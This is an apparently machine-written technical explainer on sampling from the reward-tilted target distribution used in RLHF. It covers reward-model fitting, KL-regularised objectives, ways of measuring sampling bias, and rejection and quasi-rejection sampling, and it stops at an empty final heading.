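# Sampling from learned reward and preference models

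## How a reward model defines a distribution over outputs

A generative model is a program that produces texts, images or other complex outputs at random, some far more often than others. A reward model is a neural network that developers train on human judgements to score any finished output by how much people would like it. Developers use the two together so that a chatbot's answers, for instance, score better with the reward model while staying as fluent and varied as the generative model makes them. The standard way of combining them defines a new probability distribution over whole outputs, and a good part of alignment work (the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend) consists of attempts to sample from that distribution.

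The distribution can be written in one line of algebra, but sampling from it exactly usually takes too much computation, so practitioners approximate it. They generate many outputs and keep the one with the highest score, steer the generation word by word, or retrain the generative model until its ordinary outputs score well. All of these procedures sample from a distribution that differs somewhat from the intended one, and measuring the difference requires a clear definition of the intended distribution.

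### The base model

The base model is the generative model before anyone applies the reward. For text it is a language model, which writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of a word from a fixed vocabulary. At each step the network takes the prompt x and the tokens written so far and computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The program draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it, and repeats the step until it draws the token that marks the end. Researchers call such models autoregressive. The probability of a complete output y, made up of the tokens y₁ to yₙ, is the product of the probabilities at each step:

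p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

This product lets anyone who runs the model draw an output from p, or compute p(y | x) for a supplied output, with little compute. In most chatbot pipelines the base model has already had some training on good example answers, so its outputs are readable replies rather than continuations of web text.

### Fitting the reward model to comparisons

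People find it hard to score answers consistently on an absolute scale. Comparisons are often easier and more reliable, as the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes, so reward models usually learn from pairs. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the common procedure. A language model produces two answers to the same prompt, and a human labeller marks the better one. Developers then take a copy of the language model and add a layer that outputs a single number, the reward r(x, y). According to another textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they usually read this number at the final token, so that it applies to the whole answer.

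The link between rewards and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. It sets the probability that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ at

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

where σ(u) = 1/(1 + exp(−u)) is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Two answers with equal rewards split the labellers evenly. A lead of 1 corresponds to a preference of 73%, a lead of 2 to 88% and a lead of 3 to 95%.

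Training adjusts the network to minimise the average of −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)) over the pairs in the dataset, which is logistic regression on reward differences. The loss for a pair is 0.13 if the labeller's choice scores 2 higher than the other output, and 2.13 if it scores 2 lower, so the largest corrections come from pairs where the network scores the rejected output well above the chosen one.

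Labellers often disagree. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, cite agreement rates of 68% and 72% between labellers in two well-known datasets. In the Bradley–Terry model, this disagreement sets the scale of the rewards. If 73 of 100 people prefer one answer to another, the two rewards should differ by about 1. If all labellers always agreed, the loss would keep falling as the network pushed the rewards further apart, and the size of the gap would be meaningless.

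The formula depends on assumptions that real people do not always satisfy. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists four: preferences are transitive, a single number determines them, only the difference between two rewards matters, and comparisons are independent of one another and of who makes them. When the data follow the formula, the fitting procedure recovers the true parameters, a result that *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) traces through a long statistical literature. The mathematics of the distribution is the same whether or not r is correct, so the rest of this derivation takes r as given.

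### Why scores alone are not a distribution

Suppose a base model can give only three answers to a prompt. Answer A is routine and has probability 0.90, B is better and has probability 0.09, and C is excellent and has probability 0.01. The reward model gives them rewards of 0, 1 and 3, respectively.

These three numbers are not probabilities. Rewards of 10, 11 and 13 would produce the same preferences between any two of the answers, because the Bradley–Terry formula contains only differences between rewards. More generally, Rafailov and colleagues note that adding to r any quantity that depends only on the prompt leaves every predicted comparison unchanged. Developers often shift the scores so that they average zero, but this is only a convention. One therefore can't judge how good C is from its reward of 3 without knowing the rewards of the other answers to the same prompt.

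The obvious fix is to divide exp(r) for each output by the sum of exp(r) over all outputs. The arbitrary constant cancels, and the results are positive and add up to one. For the three answers, this gives about 0.042, 0.114 and 0.844. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that alignment should aim for this distribution on questions of opinion. If people prefer apples to oranges by 70% to 30%, they say, a language model should show the same split, and this distribution reproduces the split that the reward model has learned.

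The idea works well with three sensible answers, but a real language model can produce any string of tokens, and nearly all strings are gibberish. Suppose we add a million meaningless strings to A, B and C, each with a reward of −5. Each has a weight of only 0.0067, but their total weight is about 6,738, compared with 23.8 for the three real answers, so more than 99% of draws from this distribution are gibberish. To prevent this, the reward model would have to give nonsense extremely low scores, but it was trained on little nonsense because its training pairs came from a model that writes readable text.

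Xiao and colleagues encountered this problem when they trained two language models towards exp(r) with no base model in the formula. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options a model has for each next token and is low for natural text. For OPT-1.3B, a small model, perplexity reached 2,343.56, against about 7.2 after standard training with a penalty for leaving the base model. For the larger Llama-2-7B, the gap was much smaller, at 7.15 against 5.48. They addressed the problem by confining the distribution to a set of meaningful responses and penalising everything outside it. Such a set is itself a crude base model that treats every string as either admissible or not.

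### The target distribution

An alternative to sampling from a distribution is to always choose the output with the highest reward, which in the example is C. Korbak and colleagues call this outcome distribution collapse and point out that it would happen even if r captured human preferences perfectly. A language model that maximised expected reward would put all its probability on the top-scoring text, or on a handful of texts tied for the top. They list studies of translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation in which this kind of training made outputs less fluent and more repetitive.

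The standard remedy charges a price for moving away from the base model. The price is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For a distribution q and the base model p it is

KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(y) log(q(y) / p(y)),

with the sum over all outputs y (the prompt x is the same throughout, so the notation can drop it). In words, it is the average, over outputs that one draws from q, of the logarithm of how much more probable q makes them than p does. It is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. The order of the arguments matters. A distribution that always produces C has a KL divergence of log(1/0.01), or 4.6 nats, from the base model. In the other direction the divergence is infinite, since the base model regularly produces A and B and the other distribution never does.

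The objective that most alignment methods share, explicitly or not, is then

J(q) = (expected reward under q) − β · KL(q ‖ p).

The number β, which must be positive, is the temperature, and it sets how much reward justifies a given departure from the base model. Training a language model by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is an attempt to maximise J by adjusting the model's weights. The best possible q, however, follows from a few lines of algebra. Writing both terms of J as one sum gives

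J(q) = Σ q(y) [r(y) − β log(q(y) / p(y))] = −β Σ q(y) log[q(y) / (p(y) exp(r(y)/β))].

The expression p(y) exp(r(y)/β) inside the logarithm is positive but does not add up to one. Let Z be its total over all outputs, and let π be the distribution that results from dividing by that total:

Z = Σ p(y) exp(r(y)/β),  π(y) = p(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

Replacing p(y) exp(r(y)/β) by Z · π(y) turns the objective into

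J(q) = β log Z − β · KL(q ‖ π).

The first term does not depend on q. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when q equals π. So π is the unique best distribution. It is called the target distribution or, in some papers, the tilted distribution, and Z is its partition function. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) shows that any other q falls short of the best value of J by exactly β · KL(q ‖ π), so doing well on the objective and sampling accurately from the target are the same task. The derivation in *Autoregressive Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) explicitly assumes that the base model gives every output a probability above zero. If p(y) is zero, then π(y) is also zero, whatever the reward.

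For the three answers at β = 1, the products p(y) exp(r(y)) are 0.9, 0.245 and 0.201. Their sum is Z ≈ 1.346, and dividing each product by Z gives the target distribution.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base probability p | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Reward r | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| exp(r) over its total, without the base model | 0.042 | 0.114 | 0.844 |
| Target π at β = 1 | 0.669 | 0.182 | 0.149 |
| Target π at β = 0.5 | 0.161 | 0.119 | 0.720 |

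At β = 1 the routine answer A is still the most common, but C is about fifteen times as likely as under the base model. The base model has J = 0.12, which is its expected reward because its penalty is zero. Always answering C gives a reward of 3 and a penalty of 4.6, so J = −1.6. The target has a higher J than either, at 0.297, which equals log Z.

Halving β doubles the exponent, which raises C's probability to 72%. As β decreases, B's probability first rises and then falls, because C's higher reward increasingly dominates. As β approaches zero, the target distribution puts all its probability on C, and as β grows large, it returns to the base model. Adding a constant to all the rewards multiplies Z by a fixed factor and leaves π unchanged, so it doesn't matter here that comparisons determine the rewards only up to an additive constant.

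Xiao and colleagues object to this target because it includes the base model. Labellers would choose C over A 95% of the time, yet at β = 1 the target produces A more than four times as often as C, only because the base model produced A far more often to begin with. They call this an algorithmic bias and show that it remains even when the reward model is perfect. In extreme cases, a minority opinion disappears. Tuning β does not remove the bias, because no single value brings all three answers to the proportions that exp(r) alone would give. The objection is sound for questions of taste with a few well-formed answers. For open-ended text, however, the base model distinguishes language from gibberish, which the reward model cannot do, and most methods accept the bias in exchange.

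A second measure, the total variation distance, is easier to interpret than the KL divergence. It is half the sum of |q(y) − π(y)| over all outputs, and it equals the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. Between the base model and the target, it is 0.231 at β = 1 and 0.739 at β = 0.5. So at β = 1, the frequency of any property of an answer, such as containing an insult or a factual mistake, differs between the two by at most 23.1 percentage points. Total variation never exceeds 1, while the KL divergence has no upper limit and can become large when q often produces outputs that are extremely rare under π. For the base model at β = 1, KL(p ‖ π) is 0.177 nats, which is the difference between 0.297 and the model's score of 0.12.

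### The Bayesian reading

The formula for π has the same form as Bayes' rule, in which the posterior is the prior times the likelihood, divided by a normalising constant. Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayesian inference. The base model is the prior, which describes how plausible each text is before quality is considered. The factor exp(r/β) is the likelihood, which represents the evidence that people want a particular text. The target distribution is the posterior, and Z is the overall probability of the evidence.

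The derivation by Korbak and colleagues requires rewards of zero or less, because a likelihood has to be a probability and exp(3) is about 20. The example can meet this requirement, since subtracting 3 from every reward doesn't change the target. At β = 1 the likelihoods become 0.050 for A, 0.135 for B and 1 for C. If an editor approved each answer with these probabilities, about 6.7% of what the base model writes would be approved, and A, B and C would appear among the approved answers in the proportions 0.669, 0.182 and 0.149. The target distribution is the distribution of the base model's answers given that the editor approves them.

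A hard rule is a special case. If a dialogue system must never swear, the likelihood is 0 for any text with a swear word and 1 for all others. The posterior then gives texts with swear words probability 0 and keeps the relative probabilities of the rest unchanged.

Korbak and colleagues see the main benefit of this reading as separating two problems that the terminology of reinforcement learning conflates. Choosing p, r and β is a modelling decision about what the outputs should be like. Sampling from π is an inference problem, and it has the same form whether one retrains the model or filters its outputs. A developer may sample accurately from the wrong target, or specify a good target but sample from a different distribution.

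The equivalence describes an optimum, and real training may stop well before reaching it. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) adds that the formal result probably does not apply to training runs that omit the explicit penalty and instead stop once the KL divergence from the base model reaches a threshold. It also says that such limiting results are only suggestive of what happens in practice.

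### Why nobody can add up Z

Z is quick to compute for three outputs, but for text the sum runs over every string the model could write. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten reward models to score every possible one-token answer to a question that called for a one-word reply. There were about 128,000 such answers for models with the Llama 3 vocabulary and 256,000 for those built on Gemma. They limited the exhaustive search to single tokens because the number of possible answers grows too fast with length. With the smaller vocabulary, a machine that scored a million answers a second would need about four and a half hours to score all two-token answers and 66 years to score all three-token answers. The number of possible hundred-token paragraphs has 511 digits.

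Faria and Smith (2025) point out in *Sample, Don't Search* that Z is also the mean of exp(r/β) over outputs drawn from the base model. Z can therefore be estimated by averaging over a few draws, but the estimate is poor when high-reward outputs are rare. In the example, Z is 5.60 at β = 0.5, and C accounts for 72% of it but appears only about once in a hundred draws. Twenty draws miss C with probability 0.82, and the estimate then tends to be near 1.6.

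The ratio of two target probabilities does not involve Z. It is π(y₁)/π(y₂) = [p(y₁)/p(y₂)] · exp((r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β), which is easy to compute for any two complete texts. Sampling a text from the target is harder, because a language model writes from left to right and the reward model scores only complete texts. The target probability of a first token depends on the rewards of all the texts that begin with it, and summing over them is as intractable as computing Z.

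## What sampling bias is and how it is measured

Sampling bias is the difference between the target distribution π and the distribution q that a sampling procedure actually produces. The base model p, the reward r and the temperature β fully determine π, even though nobody can compute Z for a real language model. For a given prompt, the procedure returns each output y with a definite probability q(y), however complicated its internal steps. The procedure's settings count as part of it, so a method that picks from four drafts has a different distribution, and a different bias, when it picks from sixteen.

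The simplest sampler ignores the reward and returns whatever the base model writes. In the three-answer example at β = 1, its sampling bias is that it produces the routine answer A 23 percentage points too often, the better answer B 9 points too rarely and the excellent answer C 14 points too rarely.

### Errors that look similar

A wrong reward model causes a different kind of error, because it changes π itself. If B should get a reward of 1 but the reward model gives it 2, an exact sampler produces B 37.7% of the time instead of 18.2%. The sampler still has no sampling bias, because it reproduces the distribution that the reward model defines.

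How far errors in the reward move the target distribution depends on β. A lemma in *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (2026) shows that if the factor exp(r/β) is wrong by a ratio of at most 1 + ε for every output, with ε below 1, the total variation distance between the correct and approximate targets is at most ε/(1 − ε). If every reward is within 0.1 of its correct value, this bound is 0.118 at β = 1 and 0.284 at β = 0.5. Below a β of about 0.25, the bound exceeds 1, the largest possible total variation distance, so it guarantees nothing. A small β thus makes the target sensitive to small errors in the reward, which better sampling can't correct.

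Random variation between draws is not bias either. A hundred exact draws from the target contain about 15 copies of C on average, with a standard deviation of 3.6, so a count of 10 or 20 is no reason to suspect bias. Over ten thousand draws, the standard deviation of C's share is only 0.36 percentage points, while the base model's shortfall is still 14 points, so bias is easy to distinguish from random variation. Bias is a property of the sampling procedure, so no single output is biased or unbiased.

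In survey statistics, "sampling bias" usually means that the people in a sample do not represent the population. Preference data can also have this bias, for instance when the labellers share an outlook that most users do not. This bias affects the outputs by distorting the reward model, and therefore π, so it belongs with errors in the reward.

### Why an unbiased estimate of Z does not give unbiased samples

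The word "bias" also describes estimates. An estimate is unbiased if its average over many repetitions equals the true value. A method can give an unbiased estimate of a number even when the outputs it returns follow the wrong distribution.

Importance sampling is a case in point. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, describe it as the simplest way both to estimate Z and to draw approximately from the target. One draws K outputs from a distribution q whose probabilities one can compute, and gives each output the importance weight

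w(y) = p(y) exp(r(y)/β) / q(y).

The mean of the K weights is an unbiased estimate of Z for every K. To obtain an output, the sampler picks one of the K samples with probability proportional to its weight. This pick is generally biased for any finite K.

The reason is easiest to see when K = 1 and q is the base model. The weight is then exp(r/β), which is about 20 for C, and its expected value is exactly Z. But with only one candidate, the pick is always whatever the base model wrote, so C still appears once in a hundred times.

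With two candidates, C appears 1.9% of the time, still far below the target's 14.9%. A pair that contains C has a mean weight above 10, and this large value makes the estimate of Z correct on average. But the procedure returns one output from every pair, so a pair with C counts no more than any other. Weighting each returned output by the mean weight of its batch would make the frequencies exactly right, but a user who wants a single answer can't apply that weighting. The bias shrinks as the batch grows, at a rate that depends on how rare the good outputs are.

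When sampling is exact, q equals π and every output has the same weight, Z, so the choice between candidates doesn't matter. Unequal weights therefore indicate bias in q, and most methods for measuring that bias start from the weights.

### What the bias costs

The previous section showed that a sampler's shortfall on the objective J is β times its KL divergence from the target:

J(π) − J(q) = β · KL(q ‖ π).

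Rohatgi and colleagues call the left-hand side the regret. In the example, the base model's regret is 0.177 at β = 1. At β = 0.5, the divergence is 1.483 nats and the regret is half that, 0.741.

This divergence from the target is easy to confuse with the penalty inside J, which is a KL divergence from the base model. Korbak and colleagues point out that training with the penalty minimises the divergence from the target, and that the penalty is only one term in that divergence. The base model has a penalty of zero but is 0.177 nats from the target, while the target has a penalty of 0.333. KL from the base model therefore measures how far a system has moved, but not whether it has moved closer to the target.

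A small regret does not always mean a small bias, because the identity contains the factor β. Rohatgi and colleagues state the standard inequality that twice the square of the total variation distance is at most the KL divergence. A sampler with a regret of 0.01 at β = 0.1 has a divergence of 0.1 nats, so the inequality limits the error in any event's frequency to about 22 percentage points. At β = 1, the same regret limits the error to about 7 points.

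The order of the arguments matters even more. KL(q ‖ π) averages over what the sampler produces, so outputs it never produces have little effect on it. A sampler that returns A and B in the correct proportions to each other but never returns C has a divergence from the target of −log(1 − 0.149) = 0.162 nats. This is lower than the base model's divergence, even though the base model occasionally produces C. The reverse divergence, KL(π ‖ q), averages over what the target produces and is infinite for this sampler. Zhao and colleagues recommend measuring both, because reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimises KL(q ‖ π) and can drop whole kinds of output while raising it only slightly.

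Hard rules cause the opposite failure. If the target π gives zero probability to swearing, a sampler q that swears once in a million outputs has an infinite KL(q ‖ π), but its total variation distance from π may be as small as one in a million. Which measure is appropriate depends on how serious a single forbidden output would be.

The identity can also express a reward error on the same scale. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) proves it for a sampler that draws exactly from the target of a reward f when the correct reward is f*. Write π_f and π* for the two targets. The regret under the correct reward is

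β · KL(π_f ‖ π*) = β log E[exp((f* − f)/β)] + E[f − f*],

where E is the average over outputs from π_f. If f is wrong by the same constant everywhere, the two terms cancel and the mistake costs nothing. If f gives B a reward of 2 instead of 1, the regret at β = 1 is 0.105, all of it due to the reward model.

The two kinds of error are not additive. The base model is 0.359 nats from the mistaken target and 0.177 nats from the correct one. All the measurements below compare a sampler with the target that the reward model defines, so they can't reveal errors in the reward model.

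### Bounding log Z from both sides

To compute KL(q ‖ π) directly one would need π(y), and hence Z. The importance weights offer a way round this. Since p(y) exp(r(y)/β) equals Z · π(y), the logarithm of a weight is

log w(y) = log Z + log(π(y)/q(y)).

Averaging this over draws from the sampler and over draws from the target gives two equations:

average of log w over draws from q = log Z − KL(q ‖ π),

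average of log w over draws from π = log Z + KL(π ‖ q).

Neither divergence can be negative, so the first average is a lower bound on log Z and the second is an upper bound. Each bound differs from log Z by one of the two divergences. The gap between the bounds is therefore KL(q ‖ π) + KL(π ‖ q), called the symmetrised KL divergence, and computing it does not require Z.

In the example, with the base model as sampler and β = 1, the logarithm of a weight is the reward. The average reward is 0.09 · 1 + 0.01 · 3 = 0.120 over base draws and 0.182 · 1 + 0.149 · 3 = 0.630 over target draws. The true value of log Z, 0.297, lies between these two bounds. The distance to the lower bound is 0.177, which is KL(p ‖ π), and the distance to the upper bound is 0.333, which is KL(π ‖ p). If log Z were unknown, the bounds would still show that the two divergences add up to 0.510, but not how large each one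 is.

Larger batches help to separate them. One takes the logarithm of the mean of K weights and averages it over many batches, instead of averaging the logarithms of single weights. The lower bound uses K outputs from the sampler, and the upper bound replaces one of them with an exact draw from the target. As K grows, both bounds approach log Z.

| Outputs per batch | Lower bound | Upper bound | Gap |
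|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.120 | 0.630 | 0.510 |
| 2 | 0.156 | 0.529 | 0.373 |

Once the bounds are close enough to determine log Z, one can substitute its value into the two equations to get each divergence separately. Zhao and colleagues use this method to evaluate fine-tuned language models. A fine-tuned model can compute the probability of any text it might generate, so the importance weights are easy to calculate.

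A procedure that draws several candidates and returns one is harder to evaluate, because the probability of the returned output is a sum over every batch that could have produced it. Zhao and colleagues therefore compare complete records of the procedure, which include all the candidates and the choice, and whose weights they can compute. Discarding part of a record cannot increase a KL divergence, so the gap for records is at least as large as the symmetrised divergence for the returned output. When the procedure picks from two base draws, the gap is 0.373 and the true symmetrised divergence is 0.335. They also extend both bounds to sequential Monte Carlo, which copies and drops partial outputs during generation.

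The lower bound equals the training objective J(q), which is the model's average regularised reward, divided by β. This is because multiplying log w(y) by β gives r(y) − β log(q(y)/p(y)), and J(q) is the average of this over the sampler's own outputs. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) uses this relation to compare training methods. When the methods share the same prompts, base model, reward and β, log Z is also the same, so the method with the higher average regularised reward is closer to the target in KL(q ‖ π). The comparison ranks the methods and gives the exact differences between their KL divergences, but it does not show whether even the best method is close to the target.

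### Where exact draws come from

The upper bound requires at least one exact draw from π, and drawing exactly from π is the problem all these methods are meant to solve. One draw gives an unbiased estimate of the upper bound, but the estimate may be poor. In the example with K = 1, an exact draw is A two times out of three, and its log weight is then 0, which is below log Z and even below the lower bound. Only the average over many exact draws, or over batches that contain them, is sure to lie above log Z.

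When the target is the base model's output given that it passes a test, one can get an exact sample by running the model until an output passes. Zhao and colleagues did this with a small language model to sample children's stories that a classifier rated more than 99% likely to be toxic. An exact sample could take hundreds of thousands of attempts.

Another way to get exact draws comes from earlier work on Monte Carlo methods. When the task is to write the beginning of a text given its ending, one can have the base model write 25 tokens and treat the last 10 as the given ending. The first 15 are then an exact draw from the distribution of beginnings given that ending, because the model produced both parts together. Zhao and colleagues evaluated samplers on 2,000 endings of this kind.

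The trick requires the model to have generated the condition itself, which is not the case with a learned reward. One could sample outputs until the imaginary editor of the Bayesian reading approves one, but turning exp(r/β) into an approval probability requires dividing it by its maximum over all outputs. Zhao and colleagues note that knowing this maximum would already allow rejection sampling from the base model, so the reinterpretation makes nothing easier. They had no exact draws for one of their targets, which multiplies the base probability by the tenth power of the classifier's toxicity probability. A large bias is most likely for strong targets like this one, and the upper bound is usually unavailable for them.

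Estimating log Z from the sampler's own outputs removes the need for exact draws. Karczewski, Blohm and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Tilting via Semantic Noising*, did this for a language model that writes molecules as strings of characters. They had trained it to shift its output towards a chosen chemical property by an amount the user sets. For each of six properties and sixteen strength settings, they generated 2,048 strings, estimated log Z as the logarithm of the mean weight, and subtracted the mean of the log weights. The difference estimates KL(q ‖ π).

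They also computed the unshifted model's divergence from the same target, because a figure in nats is hard to interpret on its own. At every strength, the trained model's divergence was between 51% and 56% of the unshifted model's, so training had removed roughly half of the divergence. They did not know the true distribution of molecules, so they used the unshifted model's output as the base. The result therefore measures how well the model follows the reward, but not how well it imitates real molecules.

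Karczewski and colleagues warn that the estimate is probably too low when a few outputs carry most of the weight. Even when an average over a finite sample is unbiased, its logarithm is too small on average, and underestimating log Z makes the sampler look closer to the target than it is. The three-answer example at β = 0.5 is a severe case. Twenty base draws usually miss C, and a typical sample has 18 copies of A and 2 of B. The estimated divergence is then 0.29 nats, while the true value is 1.48.

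### Effective sample size

The effective sample size is a cheaper check that needs only the weights of a batch. It is the square of their sum divided by the sum of their squares:

ESS = (w₁ + … + wₙ)² / (w₁² + … + wₙ²).

If all n weights are equal, the ESS is n. If one weight is much larger than the rest, the ESS is close to 1. It is usually interpreted as the number of exact draws that would be about as informative as the n weighted draws. In the example, with very many base draws, the ESS is 32% of n at β = 1 and 1.9% at β = 0.5, so at the lower temperature a hundred draws from the base model are about as informative as two from the target.

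The check can only use outputs that the sampler has produced. The batch of 18 copies of A and 2 of B has an ESS of 8.4 out of 20, which looks healthy, but it contains no copies of C, the answer that makes up most of the target. Replacing one copy of A with C makes the batch a much better guide to the target but lowers its ESS to 1.2. A low ESS reliably indicates that a few outputs dominate, but a high ESS may mean only that the sampler hasn't produced the important outputs. If the sampler never produces C, drawing more samples won't reveal the omission.

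Karczewski and colleagues faced a related limit, so they reported the change in a predicted property only at moderate strengths, where the importance weights were still reliable. At those strengths, the trained model achieved between 50% and 54% of the change that exact sampling would have produced. This result agrees with the divergence figures, which is reassuring, but both comparisons rely on importance weights and could share an error.

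### Small problems and test statistics

If a problem is small enough, one can list every output and compute the target distribution π exactly. Rohatgi and colleagues built such a task from strings of 5 to 10 letters, each a, b or c. The base model chooses every letter at random, and the reward rules out any string containing c, so the target is uniform over the strings of a and b. There are 32 of these at length 5 and 1,024 at length 10. The researchers drew ten times as many samples as there are permitted strings, counted how often each string occurred, and computed the KL divergence of the observed frequencies from the target.

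This measurement includes random variation as well as bias. With ten draws per permitted string, even an exact sampler would show a divergence of about 0.05 nats, because a finite set of random draws is rarely perfectly uniform. Differences between two samplers are meaningful only relative to that baseline. More draws per string would lower it, but the number of strings doubles with each extra letter, so the experiment soon requires too many draws to be practical.

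Enumeration covers every output, but it only works on tiny problems. A bias that builds up over hundreds of tokens may barely show in outputs of ten tokens. A task with a thousand permitted outputs may not include the rare, very high rewards that make real targets difficult to sample from.

For longer outputs, researchers compare summary statistics. In a second task from Rohatgi and colleagues, a small language model completes a sequence of round and square brackets, and the target consists of its completions in which every bracket closes properly. The researchers obtained exact draws by running the model until it produced such a completion, which took 16 to 58 attempts on average, depending on the prompt. They recorded the positions of the opening brackets in 10,000 of these draws and compared the resulting histogram with one from 1,000 outputs of each sampler.

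Such a comparison is easy to interpret and works even when nobody can compute the sampler's probabilities q. It detects only differences that change the chosen statistic. For example, the bracket histogram did not distinguish round brackets from square ones, so a sampler that placed every opening bracket correctly but used round brackets far too often could still match it perfectly.

Rohatgi and colleagues used three statistics for a task in which a language model writes test cases for a Python function: the lengths of the lists in the test cases, the share of list entries that were strings, and the share of lists that were distinct. The share of distinct lists can reveal when a sampler keeps repeating one valid answer, a failure that average reward would miss because every answer is valid.

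## Rejection sampling and reweighting a batch of outputs

In the Bayesian reading, an imaginary editor decides which of the base model's outputs to approve. Rejection sampling makes these decisions with a random number generator. The method goes back to John von Neumann in 1951 (Block and Polyanskiy, 2023, *The Sample Complexity of Approximate Rejection Sampling*). It requires one number in advance, r_max, which is the highest reward any output can get.

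1. Draw an output y from the base model.
2. Compute its acceptance probability, a(y) = exp((r(y) − r_max)/β), which is never above 1.
3. Draw a random number between 0 and 1. If it is below a(y), return y. Otherwise discard y and go back to step 1.

In the three-answer example at β = 1, r_max is 3, and the acceptance probabilities are the ones the editor used.

The proof that the returned outputs follow the target takes three lines. In any one round, the chance of drawing y and accepting it is p(y) · a(y). Adding this up over all outputs gives the chance of accepting anything at all,

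α = Σ p(y) exp((r(y) − r_max)/β) = Z · exp(−r_max/β).

For y to be the output of round k, the procedure must reject in the k − 1 rounds before it, so the total probability of returning y is

p(y) a(y) · [1 + (1 − α) + (1 − α)² + …] = p(y) a(y)/α = p(y) exp(r(y)/β)/Z = π(y).

The factor exp(−r_max/β) cancels, and there is no need to compute Z. In the example α is 0.067, so an exact sample takes 15 draws on average, and one sample in twenty takes more than 43. At β = 0.5 the average rises to 72.

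### Coverage and the length of the output

The average number of draws, 1/α = exp(r_max/β)/Z, is also the largest value of the ratio π(y)/p(y) over all outputs. This value is called the coverage, or sequence-level coverage when the outputs are whole texts. It is 14.9 in the example because the target makes C 14.9 times as likely as the base model does. No exact method that returns one of its own base-model draws can use fewer draws on average. In the example, C appears in 1% of draws, so a method that averages n draws returns C at most n% of the time, and it must return C 14.9% of the time to match the target.

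Coverage can grow exponentially with length. Suppose a text consists of ten independent sentences, each with the options A, B and C and the same probabilities and rewards as before, and the text's reward is the sum of the ten. The text's coverage is then 14.9 to the tenth power, or about 550 billion. Sampling the sentences separately would take only about 150 draws, but it requires a reward for each sentence, and the usual reward model scores only complete texts. Rohatgi and colleagues note that coverage can reach 2^H for a text of H tokens even if the target at most doubles the probability of each next token. They also show that, in the worst case, any method that can score only complete texts needs a similar amount of computation.

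If the highest and lowest possible rewards differ by R, the coverage is at most exp(R/β), however long the text is. The ten-sentence text needs so many samples because its rewards range from 0 to 30, not because of its length alone. With a range of 6, the coverage is at most 403 at β = 1 and about 163,000 at β = 0.5, so a low temperature can make rejection sampling impractical even for short answers.

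### When the maximum is unknown

Nobody knows r_max for a learned reward, so in practice we have to guess a ceiling c. If c is too high, the accepted outputs still follow the target, but the expected number of draws per accepted output rises by a factor of exp((c − r_max)/β). If c is too low, the formula gives outputs with rewards above c an acceptance probability above 1, so they are always accepted. The procedure then samples from the target for the reward capped at c.

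| Ceiling c | Average draws per sample | Share of C | Total variation distance from the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 2.3% | 0.126 |
| 2 | 6.1 | 6.1% | 0.089 |
| 3 (correct) | 14.9 | 14.9% | 0 |
| 5 | 110 | 14.9% | 0 |

*Sampling from Discrete Energy-Based Models with Quality/Efficiency Trade-offs* (Eikema, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2021) mentions an older method that raises the ceiling to the highest value seen so far. The sampler becomes exact in the long run, but its early outputs can be badly biased. In the example, the first draw is usually A, so the method sets the ceiling at 0 and accepts A at once. The ceiling reaches 3 only when C first appears, which takes a hundred draws on average.

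Eikema and colleagues propose quasi-rejection sampling, in which one deliberately keeps a low ceiling and measures the resulting error. It can draw from any proposal distribution q whose probabilities one can compute, such as a fine-tuned copy of the base model. Given a ceiling L on the importance weight w(y), one accepts y with probability w(y)/L, or 1 if the weight exceeds L. They prove that the total variation distance from the target is at most the total target probability of outputs whose weight exceeds L. In the table, only C has a weight above the ceiling of 1 or 2, so this bound is 0.149 in both rows, somewhat above the true distances.

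The bound explains why very large weights need not matter if they are rare. In one test, the target and the proposal are Poisson distributions, which describe random counts, with averages of 11 and 10 respectively. The weight grows without limit as the count increases, so exact rejection sampling is impossible. But very high counts are so rare that a sampler accepting a quarter of its draws has a total variation distance from the target below 0.0001.

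A good proposal can also greatly reduce the number of samples needed. When Eikema and colleagues required GPT-2, a small language model, to mention Wikileaks, plain filtering was exact but accepted only about one text in ten thousand. Using a fine-tuned model as the proposal raised the acceptance rate and gave distributions very close to the target. They also tried prompts that mention Wikileaks, which require no training, but some worked much better than others.

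Another target consisted of biographies of scientists, half of them women. The base model wrote about a female scientist 0.14% of the time. Fine-tuning towards the target produced a proposal with 69.0% scientists and 27.3% women. Quasi-rejection sampling raised these shares to 99.7% and 44.8% when it accepted one draw in ten, and to 99.8% and 49.5% when it accepted one in a thousand. At one in ten, the total variation distance from the target was still 0.27, so some property of the texts was 27 percentage points off, even though the share of women was off by only about 5.

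Eikema and colleagues estimated these distances from a million draws from the proposal, so the estimates, like the effective sample size, miss outputs that were never drawn. The researchers show that if the proposal cannot produce some outputs, raising the cap cannot bring their bound below the target probability of those outputs. Many text generators have this limitation because they choose each token from a short list of the most likely ones, as did the translation model that the researchers used to propose paraphrases.

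### When the loop has to stop

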